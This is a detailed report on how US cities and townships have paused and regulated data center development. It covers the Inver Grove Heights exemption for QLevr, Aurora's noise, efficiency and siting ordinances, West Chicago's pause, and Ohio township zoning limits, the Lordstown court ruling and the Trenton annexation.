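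The figure is $30 million per megawatt for a 5 MW data center. Construction typically costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, excluding the computers, so QLevr was claiming at least twice the likely cost of the building. By September, Kuboushek was using $20 million as the low figure. Coen (2026), in *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center*, reported that the developer based its estimates on contracts and other sunk costs, although the council had never approved the site plan.

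Even $20 million was far from certain. A developer that defeats a pause usually wins an order requiring the city to process its application. To win damages, it generally must also prove something such as a violation of its constitutional rights or a taking of its property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking, so a developer would have difficulty proving that a one-year pause was one.

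The city's insurance covered only $1 million. A $20 million award would have left taxpayers to pay $19 million, or about $530 for each of the city's roughly 36,000 residents. If the city had a 10% chance of losing that much, its expected loss was about $2 million before legal fees. Many residents had said they were willing to spend tax money on those fees, but the damages would have cost them much more.

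### The exemption

QLevr's lawyers offered to drop the lawsuit without any payment if the city excluded the project from the pause. The council accepted on September 14, and the pause still applies to everyone else.

Council member Tony Scales supported the pause in June, telling residents that "if you're willing to stand with the city, I'll stand with you", but voted for the exemption in September. MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the city kept fighting, residents would pay a lot of money and "it's still going to happen". T'Kach cast the only vote against the exemption. She promised to reconsider the city's ordinances so that the city wouldn't end up in the same position again.

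The exemption was a reasonable settlement because the project was small, the company had a plausible claim, and the city avoided a loss it couldn't insure. The council was due to vote on the site plan on September 28, and Coen reported that the developer was expected to agree to safeguards against noise and other problems. The city already knew about the threatened lawsuit in May and might have obtained similar promises then, instead of fighting the company over the summer and then giving up.

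Nashville had more success in court. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reports that in October a federal court largely dismissed a lawsuit by the developer DC BLOX over the city's pause on data center permits. The ruling shows that a developer's threat to sue isn't enough reason to abandon a pause, but Tennessee law differs from Minnesota's, so Inver Grove Heights might still have lost.

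### How a city can deal with a pending project

Before drafting a pause, a city should check for pending applications and find out when each decision is due. In Inver Grove Heights, the planning commission reviewed QLevr's project on April 7. If the company had a complete application on file by then, even the full 120 days for a decision would have ended by August 5, less than six weeks after the council adopted the pause. Hoodline reported that the site plan would stay on hold during the moratorium, but the moratorium alone couldn't suspend the decision deadline.

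An environmental review could delay the city's zoning decision. Residents petitioned for an environmental assessment worksheet, a study of whether a project could have significant environmental effects. They needed 100 signatures and submitted 712. MPR News reported that the petition paused the development for up to 30 days. Minnesota law extends the deadline for a zoning decision when another law requires a process like this to finish first. The city can also ask the applicant to agree to more time, which a developer may prefer to a quick denial.

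If the council wants its pause to cover a pending project, it should deny the application in writing before the deadline, give the interim ordinance as the reason, and let the company apply again when the pause ends. The ordinance shouldn't name the site, and staff should start the study at once.

Exempting pending projects is legally safer, but the city then has to judge them under rules it considers inadequate. That is easier to accept for a 5 MW building than for a campus of several hundred megawatts. A city that chooses this option should exempt every complete application filed before a set date. Inver Grove Heights exempted one company after the company sued, so the next developer may sue too.

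## Replacing the pause with permanent rules: Aurora, Illinois

In March 2026, Aurora replaced its pause with permanent rules, which neither Eagan nor Minneapolis had done by early December. The rules are strict for new data centers but do much less about the existing one whose noise helped persuade the city to act.

### The noise on Diehl Road

CyrusOne started operating a data center on Aurora's east side in April 2025. IPM Newsroom's *How Aurora and DeKalb are dealing with data centers* reports that neighbors complained persistently and that noise was one of the first problems to reach the new mayor, John Laesch.

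Accounts differ on which machines caused the noise. The Real Deal's *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints* described "unlivable" noise from backup generators. Laura Evans, who lives nearby, blamed the chillers in Fox 32 Chicago's *Data centers spark debate across Chicagoland*: "It's the fans on the roofs. It's not the generators." Limiting generator tests would not reduce noise from the chillers.

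By September 2025, five more data center projects were seeking approval, according to John Curley, the city's chief development services officer. Aurora's zoning code did not define data centers and treated them as warehouses, which developers could build in the right district without a public hearing or a council vote.

### Why warehouses had to wait too

On September 25, 2025, the city council voted 10–1 to pause new data centers and warehouses, and expansions of existing ones, for 180 days. The City of Aurora's *Proposed Changes to Data Center Requirements* (2026), a staff presentation, explains that the pause had to cover warehouses because the code didn't separate the two uses. Staff also used the time to look for warehouse rules that would bring better-paid jobs and fewer trucks.

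Alderman Carl Franco, who cast the only vote against Aurora's pause, argued that the council didn't have enough information to justify such a sweeping measure and that the pause might discourage investment. The lack of information is a weak objection, because a pause is a way to get information, but Franco was right that Aurora's pause was broad. A city can avoid halting warehouses by defining data centers in the pause itself, as Manitowoc County did.

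The pause exempted applications already on file. Holmes (2025), in *Aurora City Council approves temporary moratorium on new data centers*, reported that it also exempted routine repairs that didn't add capacity. Aurora so avoided the fight that Inver Grove Heights had with QLevr, but it let pending projects go ahead under the old code.

The City of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium* describes two options for other developers. A developer could apply during the pause, but would get final approval only after the new rules took effect and only if the project met them. A developer who had been preparing an application could instead claim hardship and ask to proceed under the old rules.

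Other cities could usefully copy the first option, because the developer loses little time and gains no right to the old rules. The hardship option is riskier. The city warned in its FAQ that if it kept extending the pause, developers could use hardship requests to get data centers approved as warehouses without a council vote.

### How the city spent the 180 days

A task force of senior staff from development, zoning, sustainability and the law department did the research. They met with the data center operators CyrusOne and Edged, environmental groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and nearby municipalities, and compared the rules of 15 communities. The public part of the process came late.

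| Date | Step | Days since the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2025 | Council adopts the pause | 0 |
| February 12, 2026 | Open house on the proposed rules | 140 |
| February 18 | Planning commission opens the zoning item and postpones it | 146 |
| March 3 | Council committee reviews the operating and building rules | 159 |
| March 4 | Planning commission takes up the zoning rules | 160 |
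| March 18 | Council committees review the whole package | 174 |
| March 24 | Council adopts four ordinances | 180 |

The City of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium Survey Responses Summary* (2026) covers 136 responses from February 8 to 17, including nine from people who lived elsewhere. Many respondents wanted a permanent ban. The survey was small for a city of about 180,000 and open to anyone who chose to answer, so it can't show what most residents think, but it gave staff a list of complaints to work through.

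One respondent reported an electric bill that rose from about $125 to $750 in a month. Data centers can't explain most of that increase, since the city, in its answers, put the regional rise in supply charges at 10% to 15%.

Staff first proposed limiting storage to half of a site's use in the office, research and light industrial district, and capping the number of truck docks. Within forty days, public testimony led them to drop both limits and propose instead that the council decide on each new warehouse there.

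### March 23, 24 or 25?

The City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) gives March 23 as the end of the pause, while Fox 32 Chicago's *Residents voice concerns ahead of end of Aurora data center pause* (2026) gives March 25. Staff planned to lift the pause by March 24.

All three dates are consistent with a 180-day pause. If the count starts on September 26, the 180th day was March 24, and March 25 was the first day after the pause. If September 25 counts as the first day, the 180th was March 23.

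By the city's date, the pause would have expired the day before the vote, so the Development Services Department invoked a one-time 30-day extension before the council voted. This moved the end to April 22 if the original end date was March 23. WNIJ's *Aurora passes some of the strongest data center regulations in Illinois* (2026) says the council extended the pause, but the city attributes the decision to the department and is the better source on its own procedure.

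The council passed the rules that night and didn't need the rest of the month. Minneapolis would have benefited from extra time like this after its mayor's veto in November. A city can avoid the counting problem by writing the last day of the pause into the ordinance.

### Where a new data center can go

Aurora divided its rules among four ordinances.

| File number | Subject | Main change |
|---|---|---|
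| 26-0112 | Data center zoning | Definition, council approval, distances and performance standards |
| 26-0092 | Operations and privacy | Annual reports, generator testing and protection of biometric data |
| 26-0115 | Building code | Sound and vibration tests before a data center opens |
| 26-0114 | Warehouses and vibration | Council approval for warehouses in one district, and a common vibration limit |

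In the zoning text that staff sent to the council, the City of Aurora (2026) defined a data center as one or more buildings with "working servers that primarily provide" the storage and processing of digital data. The definition includes cryptocurrency mines. It sets no minimum size, and "primarily" describes the servers rather than the building, so read literally, it covers a hospital with a server room. The wording that planning commissioners wanted in Hastings, Minnesota, would work better because it is based on the site's main use.

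Data centers are now a conditional use in three districts, two for manufacturing and one for offices, research and light industry. A conditional use needs a public hearing and a council vote. The planning commission had recommended banning data centers from two of the three districts, but staff warned that a ban could lead to a lawsuit.

The required distances achieve much of what the commission wanted. Chillers on a roof must be at least 1,500 feet from any lot with a home, school or hospital. Chillers and generators on the ground must be at least 1,000 feet away, and generators can't go on a roof. A circle with a 1,500-foot radius covers 162 acres, so a single rooftop chiller needs that much land around it free of homes, schools and hospitals.

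Aurora had 20 vacant parcels totaling 191 acres in the office and research district, and four vacant industrial parcels larger than five acres, totaling 43 acres. The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on future data center developments* reported Curley's view that very few of the remaining parcels met the distance rules, unless developers tore down existing buildings.

A developer could argue that this is effectively a ban, and the city concedes that municipalities usually can't prohibit a use outright. Aurora would answer that the distances address a noise problem it has already had, and that redevelopment is still possible. That's a fair answer, but it would be stronger if the city could name at least one site that qualifies.

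The city mails notice letters only to owners within 250 feet of the property, so a family living 1,200 feet from proposed chillers might not get one, even though their home is close enough to keep the chillers off the data center's roof.

### The noise limits

Illinois already sets a separate noise limit for each of nine octave bands, or ranges of pitch. These limits cover low hums, but the City of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium Proposed Changes* calls the standard difficult to measure. The city kept it and added a single limit in A-weighted decibels, a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. Using both makes sense because an inspector can check the single limit quickly and the state standard still covers low hums.

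Staff proposed a limit of 59 decibels at the data center's property line from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and 49 decibels at night. WGN's *'White noise on steroids'* (2026) reported that the council amended the decibel limits on March 24, and WNIJ reported that it voted to lower maximum sound levels. The final limits may therefore be stricter than those staff proposed, and a developer would need to check the city code for them.

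The proposed night limit was not unusual, since Inver Grove Heights allows 50 decibels at night. Aurora's rules are stricter mainly because of the distances and tests they require.

Staff expected the combination to produce about 40 decibels by day at the nearest home, 1,500 feet from rooftop chillers. Sound drops by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so it would fall from 59 decibels at the property line to 40 at the home if the home were about nine times as far from the chillers as the line. That would put the property line about 170 feet from the chillers. If the line is 500 feet away, equipment that just meets the limit there would produce about 50 decibels at the home, unless buildings or hills in between blocked some of the sound.

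The draft sets the limits as "constant-minimum noise thresholds" but does not define the term, which presumably means the steady level that remains when louder sounds stop. It also requires vibration monitors "at spacing of no less than 500 feet" along property lines near homes. Staff meant one monitor every 500 feet, but the wording sets a minimum distance between monitors and no maximum.

The building code ordinance addresses the risk that a noise study done at the time of zoning approval may be based on equipment that is never bought. Developers often build the shell of a data center first and install most of the equipment later, when they have a customer. Staff cited a local project that took more than six and a half years from zoning approval to full installation.

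Aurora therefore requires new modeling when a developer applies for a building permit and a test at full operation once the equipment is installed. The city chooses the engineer, the developer repays the cost plus 10%, and nobody can occupy the building until the results show that it complies. Owners must repeat the test whenever they add noisy equipment. This is the strongest part of Aurora's package, because the city doesn't have to rely on a forecast or sue a company that is already operating.

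### Electricity and water

The zoning text limits power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the energy a data center uses to the energy its computers use. Aurora's maximum is 1.2, while the industry average is about 1.5 to 1.6. The building also can't consume more than 0.2 liters of drinking water for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, a measure called water usage effectiveness (WUE).

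Both limits are ratios, so neither caps a data center's total use. A 300 MW data center could meet both if it were efficient enough, although Aurora has little room for one. Eagan's 20 MW threshold limits size but does not require efficiency.

In its answers to questions, the city lists existing data centers from six operators as examples that meet the requirements. Its figures don't show any of the six meeting both the energy and water limits. Colovore's data center in Aurora has a PUE of about 1.33 and LuxConnect's in Luxembourg about 1.3, so both exceed the energy limit. Meta meets the energy limit but uses about 0.24 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Google, Amazon and Switch also meet the energy limit, but the city gives no water figures for them.

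The limits are also harder to meet together, because saving water usually takes more electricity. A well-designed facility can probably comply because the region's winters are cold, but the city would have made a better case by citing a facility that met them.

Aurora's zoning text prohibits evaporative chillers only if they use drinking water, which appears to allow a system that runs on treated wastewater. Summaries of the rules describe a broader ban on evaporative cooling.

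A new or expanded data center must also have on-site renewable generation with a capacity of at least 25% of its peak demand, or batteries that can supply half its peak demand for 15 minutes. If neither is feasible, the owner can pay for renewable energy or batteries elsewhere. The text bans nuclear reactors on site.

Most developers will probably choose batteries, which need far less land than solar panels. The batteries must discharge first during grid emergencies and the peak periods that the utility declares. They could prevent a brief voltage drop in the neighborhood, but a summer peak lasts hours, so 15 minutes of storage will do little to reduce the need for new power plants.

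### Annual reports and fingerprints

The City of Aurora's *Aurora Responsible Data Center Ordinance* (2026) requires every data center to report its energy and water use by April 1 each year, along with independent daytime and nighttime noise measurements. The city must publish the data by June 1. Violations can cost up to $1,000 a day.

Survey respondents worried that technology companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business, and the size of the fines supports that concern. A violation lasting all year would cost a company at most $365,000, about 0.1% of the price of a $350 million CyrusOne project in Aurora. A court can also order other corrective action, which a company would have more reason to avoid.

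The privacy chapter copies much of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Companies need written consent to collect the data and can't sell it. An officer of each company must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and people can sue for $1,000 or more per violation. The chapter stays in force even if the state repeals its law.

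The chapter has little to do with a data center's effects on its neighborhood. The city says that data centers generally don't collect personal data, although the chapter also covers any company doing business inside one. For now, it mostly adds paperwork to an existing duty. The ordinance also mistakenly sends lawsuits to the "18th Judicial Circuit Court of Kane County", but Kane County is in the 16th circuit, and the 18th is DuPage County's.

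### What one applicant would have to do

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200,000-square-foot data center whose computers draw 20 MW. The developer must first record sound levels at the site for a full week, then submit independent studies of noise, water and energy, plus a vibration model. The water study must cover daily and seasonal demand, the source of the water, chemical additives, possible leaks and the temperature of any discharge.

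Before the council votes, the city posts signs, mails and publishes notices, and holds a hearing. It will probably also require a development agreement, a contract that lets it demand a new sound study within 30 days. According to the city's announcement, the agreement is mandatory, but under the zoning text, the zoning administrator decides whether to require it.

| Subject | Limit for this project |
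|---|---|
| Total power | 24 MW, which leaves 4 MW for cooling and everything else |
| Drinking water | About 25,000 gallons a day |
| Renewable generation or batteries | 6 MW of generation, or 12 MW of batteries for 15 minutes (3 megawatt-hours) |
| Chillers | 1,000 feet from homes, schools and hospitals on the ground, 1,500 feet on the roof |
| Generators | 1,000 feet away, on the ground, with modern emission controls |
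| Noise at the property line, as staff proposed | 59 decibels by day, 49 at night |
| Parking | 29 spaces, and room for the 170 that a warehouse would need |

The table assumes that the computers run at full load and that the facility just meets the efficiency limit, even at its peak. The water allowance is about what 85 households use. If the facility relied on evaporation for all its cooling, it would need roughly nine times as much water.

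Six megawatts of solar panels would take around 30 acres, and the average vacant parcel in the office and research district has fewer than 10. The roof would hold half of that capacity at best. Even if the panels fit, they would supply only about 4% of the electricity over a year, because the rule counts their maximum output, which they seldom reach.

The parking rule provides for the data center's eventual closure. The owner must then remove the old chillers and generators, and the next business will have space for its workers' cars.

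### What the rules don't reach

An existing data center can keep its old zoning as a warehouse until its owner demolishes and rebuilds at least half of a building's footprint. Rebuilding after a fire or natural disaster doesn't count. The operating rules also treat a project as existing if it had zoning approval by March 25, 2026, even if it was still unbuilt.

That leaves out much of what worried residents. Aurora had five operating data centers and five more in development when the council voted, and Illinois Times reported that CyrusOne owned two of the ten. Any of the five in development that already had zoning approval can follow the old distance and efficiency rules. The building code tests may still apply when their owners install equipment, so the building code ordinance could be more useful over the next few years than the stricter zoning.

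Existing data centers must file the annual reports and privacy certificates. They can test generators only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., no more than two at a time. The City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026) says they must also monitor vibration continuously, but the adopted operating rules don't require this.

The ordinance is less clear about what happens when an old chiller wears out. It says that replacement equipment must meet the zoning standards "for any Data Center Facilities developed after March 25, 2026". This could mean that replacement equipment at every data center must meet the standards for new data centers, or that the rule applies only to new data centers. Under the first reading, CyrusOne might be unable to replace a rooftop chiller within 1,500 feet of homes. An owner would almost certainly challenge that as interference with an established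 use, so the second reading carries less legal risk for the city, though it is worse for the neighbors.

Evans and other CyrusOne neighbors therefore depend mostly on the company and the state's noise limits. In July 2026, WAND-TV's *Aurora residents say data center noise is disrupting daily life* reported that residents still heard a constant hum despite the company's work. On September 3, CyrusOne said it had put up sound wall panels on three sides of one building and was still installing frames for the silencers on its chillers.

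### The response, and the months since

The council meeting on March 24 lasted nearly five hours, and most of the 17 speakers opposed more data centers, according to The Voice's *Aurora approves new, first-of-its kind regulations on data center development* (2026). But Grant Dixie, who attended the February open house, told Fox 32 that the city had room for some, "to a limit".

CyrusOne declined to comment on the pause when the city adopted it. Weilbacher (2025) reported in *Suburban pushback slows Chicago's data center boom* that the company said it was working with local leaders on sound walls. The city argues that clear rules encourage responsible developers. That is plausible for a company that already has a suitable site, but for one without a site, the rules mostly make it easier to see that Aurora has little land to offer.

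Such a company can look elsewhere in the region. *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches* (Howell, 2026) contrasts Aurora's rules with those of DeKalb, which places few requirements on data centers. The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition praised Aurora's ordinance but regretted that its protections weren't statewide (*ICJC Applauds Passage of Data Center Ordinance in Aurora*, 2026). A week earlier, Joliet had approved what would be the state's largest data center. Laesch wants Illinois to pass the POWER Act, a bill on the effects of large electricity users.

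Two more applications were under review in Aurora in March. As of early December, no data center appears to have won approval under the new rules, and the city doesn't appear to have fined anyone or amended the ordinances. The first reports covering a period under the new rules are due on April 1, 2027. The noise readings in them could help residents near existing data centers, because an independent measurement above the state limit would be stronger evidence than a complaint.

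### West Chicago borrows the idea

West Chicago, a smaller city north of Aurora, learned about a data center after construction had started. *Data centers up for discussion tonight* (2026), a local newsletter, reported that council member Julieta Alcántar-Garcia found out because the developer, Colovore, had asked the state for a permit to run a diesel generator. The previous council had allowed data centers in manufacturing areas in November 2024, so Colovore needed building permits but no special approval from the council.

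The city council voted 12–0 for a 180-day pause on data centers and battery storage. The Daily Herald's *Aurora, West Chicago compare notes on success of data center moratoriums* (2026) dates the pause to July 20, but the newsletter and Govly's meeting summary (2026) date the vote to July 6. July 20 may be the day the pause took effect. The pause ends 180 days later, on January 2, 2027, if counted from July 6, or on January 16 if counted from July 20. The pause doesn't stop Colovore's project.

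On August 10, Laesch told about 50 people at West Chicago's city hall that Aurora's old system "was not working" and that the new ordinances gave the city more control over what came in. Laesch said data centers bring construction jobs, but "it really comes down to revenue". Aurora's existing data centers paid more than $1.9 million in property taxes in 2024, about 3% of what Hut 8 projected for one much larger project in Logan County. So West Chicago should compare any developer's forecast with Aurora's actual tax bills.

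West Chicago Mayor Daniel Bovey said the city had received an "explosion" of inquiries from developers and didn't intend to rule out data centers. About half of the 23 questions residents submitted came from people who didn't want any data centers.

West Chicago can adopt Aurora's sound tests and reporting rules with few changes, but it will have to consider batteries more carefully. Aurora requires most new data centers to install batteries or renewable generation, while West Chicago has paused battery storage to study its effects.

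## When the project lies across the boundary: Ohio townships

Many Ohio townships, unlike Aurora and West Chicago, can't write rules for the land their residents are worried about. Some have no zoning, and a city can annex land from any of them.

WYSU reported in February 2026 that Ohio communities had resisted data centers with mixed success. Success may mean that trustees stop a project, get the developer to change it, or only delay applications that nobody has filed yet. A pause can delay applications, but trustees also need lasting control over the land to stop or change a project for good.

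### No permits to withhold in Hamilton Township

Danielle Fletcher lives in Hamilton Township, a community of about 1,400 people on the Ohio River in Lawrence County. WYSU described her campaign for a moratorium, prompted by a data center planned across the street. WOUB's *An incoming Lawrence County data center divides the community* reported that heavy equipment had already arrived one Thursday evening in December 2025. Residents learned the next day about a ribbon cutting for an "AI Center of Excellence".

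The developer, Strata Expanse of Texas, planned a data center covering 10 to 12 acres of a 40-acre site. It bought two of its three parcels from the Lawrence Economic Development Corp., a private organization that recruits employers to the county. Strata didn't ask for a tax abatement, so the corporation didn't have to notify the public.

Bob Blankenship, a township trustee, said the trustees "had no input whatsoever". He also sits on the corporation's board, which had discussed the potential for data centers in the county at its October meeting, though that doesn't show that he knew about this project.

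A moratorium would have done little to help Fletcher. Hamilton Township had no zoning, so Strata didn't need the trustees' approval. The trustees held a special meeting about creating zoning, but Ohio requires a township's voters to approve its first zoning plan, and new zoning can't force out a use that already exists. WOUB reported that the township would have to exempt the Strata project.

The nearby city of Ironton adopted a one-year pause in January 2026 because of the same project, but a city's pause has no force in a township. Development Docket's *How Twenty-Plus Ohio Communities Wrote Their Own Data-Center Rules* (2026) reported that Hamilton Township still had no pause at the end of April. The trustees don't appear to have adopted one since, and Strata doesn't appear to have announced that the data center is open. Fletcher's campaign has therefore neither stopped nor delayed the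 project, though zoning could still give the township a say over any future data centers. Strata has told the development corporation that it might build more in the county.

Supporters say the data center will be better for the area than most. Its cooling contractor told WOUB that the cooling system would use the temperature of the ground instead of fans or evaporating water. Dean Greene, a solar consultant who helped recruit Strata, said the project would have eight megawatts of solar power for every megawatt of data center. Solar panels need around five acres per megawatt, so eight megawatts would fill the 40-acre site. Unless the data center is very small, most of the panels will have to go somewhere else.

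Zoning would have let the township turn some of these promises into conditions. As it is, residents have to trust the company, and even its promise to hire locally isn't in writing.

### Muhlenberg Township waits until February 2027

Muhlenberg Township, in Pickaway County south of Columbus, had zoning in place. In February 2026, its trustees began a 12-month pause on accepting planning applications for data centers. Pacifico Energy had proposed a campus with a data center and its own power plant.

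Trustee Jeff Wippel said the pause would "hold things off for a year" while the township got its zoning in order and waited to see what the state did. *Muhlenberg, Ohio, Imposes One-year Moratorium on New Data Center Projects* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that he also said a committee would review data centers and that the pause would expire on February 3, 2027.

Reports disagree about where the campus would go. Oladimeji places it near the township, while Development Docket places it inside. The pause blocks the data center's zoning approval until February if the site is inside the township, but otherwise doesn't affect the project. Even if the site is inside, the trustees would have little control over the power plant, because a state board approves plants of 50 MW or more.

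Pacifico doesn't appear to have withdrawn the project or started building it, and the trustees don't appear to have adopted permanent rules. The zoning commission and the trustees must each hold a hearing before the trustees vote on new rules. A township zoning change normally takes effect 30 days after the trustees adopt it, so they would have to vote by January 4, 2027, to have new rules in force when the pause ends. A 12-month pause therefore gives Ohio township officials about 11 months to write and adopt rules.

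### What trustees can regulate

Ohio townships get their zoning power from chapter 519 of the Ohio Revised Code. The chapter lets township trustees regulate the location, height and size of buildings, their distance from the property line, and the use of land. A township that adopts limited home rule under chapter 504 gains some powers but still has fewer than a city or village.

Phil Pegg, a trustee in Vienna Township in northeastern Ohio, told WYSU that "we can't just ban an industry. What we can do is regulate it." A township could make rules about distances and noise like Aurora's. A limit on megawatts would be riskier, because chapter 519 mentions the size of buildings but not the electricity they use.

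The chapter doesn't expressly let trustees suspend applications while they write new rules, and the Ohio Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided whether they can. Trustees can argue that the power to write zoning rules implies a power to hold applications for a reasonable time while they write them. That argument is stronger for Jerome Township's nine-month pause than for the two-year pause that Montgomery Township, in Ashland County, chose in June 2026.

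A developer could challenge a township's pause on two grounds. If the pause amounts to a zoning change, the trustees had to hold the required hearings first, and many boards adopt a pause at a single meeting. If it isn't a zoning change, the trustees need another source of legal authority for it. A township could avoid most of this trouble by adopting the pause as a temporary zoning amendment, with all the hearings, but a developer could apply before the hearings are finished.

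Opponents could also seek a referendum on an amendment. They would have 30 days to collect signatures equal to 35% of the votes cast in the area at the last election for governor, or 700 signatures if 2,000 people voted. Development Docket points out that a developer could pay for a signature drive to overturn a pause, but residents can use the same process against a rezoning that favors a data center.

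There is an exception for "megaprojects", which the state defines by their investment and jobs. A zoning change related to a megaproject takes effect immediately, with no referendum. Development Docket warns that large data centers could qualify. The trustees must still approve the change, so a developer can't use the exception to force a project on an unwilling board.

A village without zoning can adopt it by a council vote, whereas a township without zoning, such as Hamilton Township, would need an election. Bowerston, a village of about 350 people, asked Harrison County officials what it could do about a data center company that had contacted it. A county commissioner said it could do nothing, but its council can adopt zoning.

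Sprigg Township, in Adams County, adopted a 12-month pause in March 2026 after residents objected to a data center near a former power plant. The developer expected the project to use 31 times as much energy as the rest of the county. *Ohio Moratoria* calls the pause "voluntary". If that is accurate, the pause works only as long as the developer chooses to respect it.

### What the Ohio Supreme Court decided about Lordstown

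Development Docket expected a case from the village of Lordstown to affect every local pause in Ohio. The developer, Bristolville 25, had bought industrial land there in February 2025 to build a data center, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). On October 20, 2025, it submitted a draft site plan for four three-story data centers. A village official replied the next day that the council was considering a ban.

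The council passed the ban two weeks later. In January 2026, it replaced the ban with a 180-day moratorium, which it later extended to the end of the year. Bristolville submitted its plan 11 weeks before the moratorium, not days before as some reports say, though the ban came soon after the plan.

Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village review its plan under the old rules. It relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), in which the court held that builders secure their right to a permit when they apply for it.

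On October 20, 2026, exactly a year after the company submitted its plan, the court ruled unanimously for Lordstown. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) explains that a developer in Lordstown must complete a site plan review and get the planning commission's approval before applying for a zoning permit. Bristolville had only started the review, so the village had no duty to consider its proposal.

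The decision is narrow. The court found that Bristolville had misapplied *Gibson*, so a developer with a complete permit application may still have a right to have it reviewed under the old rules. Lordstown also has home rule because it is a village. Its mayor, Jackie Woodward, called the ruling a victory for "all the municipalities in Ohio" in The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026). In Ohio law, municipalities are cities and villages, so her description doesn't include townships.

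A township that requires a site plan review before a permit application could still use the court's reasoning to argue that a developer in the middle of that review has no right to a decision. But it would also have to show that it had the power to impose the pause.

Another case may show how broadly the ruling applies. The developer K-Nova II applied for site plan approval in the village of Commercial Point on April 1, 2026, and paid a fee of more than $534,000. A village official certified the application as complete the next day, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*, which relies on the company's petition. The council adopted an 18-month pause on May 4 and tried to return the fee.

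K-Nova is in a stronger position than Bristolville because Commercial Point had accepted its application as complete and had earlier zoned the land only for data centers. The village can reply that site plan approval is only a preliminary step there too. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so Lordstown's victory may not protect a local government that has a complete application on file.

### Where a township's pause stops

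A township's zoning covers only the township's land outside cities and villages. Muhlenberg's pause therefore has no effect in Ashville, a village in the same county. Ashville tentatively agreed to cooperate on two data centers and is now in a dispute over a public vote. Canton Township's 12-month pause doesn't cover land that the city of Canton has already annexed for data centers.

A site can also cross a boundary. Bristolville's 133-acre site extends from Lordstown into Jackson Township, in Mahoning County, where Lordstown's moratorium doesn't apply. In southeastern Ohio, a New York developer asked officials about 300 acres in Athens and Dover townships. The Athens County Independent reported that Athens Township's trustees adopted a one-year pause, which can't stop construction in Dover Township.

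Neighboring governments can reduce this problem by acting together, because shared rules would leave a developer less to gain by moving a project nearby. Near Toledo, the cities of Waterville and Maumee and five townships adopted pauses between December 2025 and April 2026. Providence Township borrowed the wording of its pause from Waterville Township and planned to follow the recommendations of that township's study committee.

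### How a city annexes township land

Annexation can end a township's control over a site. In June 2026, the city of Trenton was trying to annex 601 acres from Madison and St. Clair townships, in Butler County. Amazon Web Services hoped to build 18 buildings on the land. The site was more than four times the size of the 141-acre data center project already under way in the city.

The annexation would also have ended a county pause on some of the land. Butler County controls zoning in Madison and five other townships, and it had just adopted its six-month pause for all six. St. Clair has its own zoning, so the county's pause didn't apply there. After annexation, Trenton's city council would have controlled the zoning of the whole site.

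*As Trenton pursues 600-acre annexation, neighboring residents worry* (Knobel and DeLancey, 2026) reports that Trenton was using a "Type 3" annexation, a procedure for significant economic development projects. To qualify, a project needs more than $10 million in private investment and more than $1 million in new annual payroll, which are very low thresholds for a hyperscale data center.

| Step | What the law requires | What happened in Trenton |
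|---|---|---|
| Petition | Every owner of the land signs, and the county commissioners receive the petition | The petition covered 601 acres |
| Services | The city states which services it will provide | Trenton told Madison that it would look after the roads, but the two had no formal agreement |
| Response | The city and each township consent or object | Madison objected on August 24, St. Clair on August 25 |
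| County decision | The commissioners check whether the petition meets the legal conditions | The county canceled its hearing after Trenton withdrew |
| Acceptance | The city council votes to accept the land | Not reached |
| Zoning | The old zoning stays until the city replaces it | Not reached |

A pause could briefly outlast an annexation because the old zoning stays in force at first. The city council can end the pause by adopting its own zoning for the land.

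### Why the two townships objected

All three Madison trustees voted against the annexation. In WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land*, their president, Jeff Willoughby, gave three legal reasons: the annexation would create an island of township land that was hard to serve, it would split roads between jurisdictions, and the petition described the parcels incorrectly.

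Residents had other worries, including noise, stormwater and the view from their front doors. Amazon had offered each township $5 million, although St. Clair had 358 acres of the project and Madison had 243. Willoughby said Trenton treated the negotiations as a financial transaction, while the trustees wanted protections for residents first. St. Clair trustee Dustin Gadd complained that the city had communicated too little and too late.

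The trustees had also prepared in case they lost. A week before the votes, Dippold (2026) reported in *Townships move to capture future data center tax revenue* that both townships were setting up a tax increment financing district on the site. In such a district, the tax on any increase in the property's value pays for local improvements. The district would have remained in place after annexation, so the townships could have kept some of the money from a data center they no longer controlled, though the district wouldn't have given them any say over noise.

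### Does a township's rejection end the matter?

An objection sends the decision to the county commissioners. In a Type 3 annexation, they must approve the petition if it meets the conditions in the law. Those conditions cover matters such as roads, boundaries and services, but not the noise of a future data center.

Trenton could probably have fixed the problems Willoughby identified by correcting the description of the land, signing an agreement to maintain the roads and redrawing the boundary to avoid creating an island. Judi Boyko, the county administrator, said she understood that the process allowed such corrections. The objections were therefore more likely to delay the annexation than to prevent it.

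County commissioners have more discretion in an ordinary annexation, and they don't always side with the city. In 2018, Clermont County's commissioners voted 2–1 against moving 96 acres from Stonelick Township to the village of Owensville, although seven of the 13 owners supported the move (Clermont County's *Commissioners deny annexation; approve Milford amendment* (2018)). In 2025, Montgomery County's commissioners let the city of Union annex 86 acres of Butler Township, although township leaders disapproved, according to Dayton Daily News' *Montgomery County Commission approves annexation of Butler Twp. land into Union*.

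Butler County's commissioners never had to decide on Trenton's petition because the city withdrew it by September 15, ahead of a November vote on whether to ban large data centers there. Trenton doesn't appear to have filed another since.

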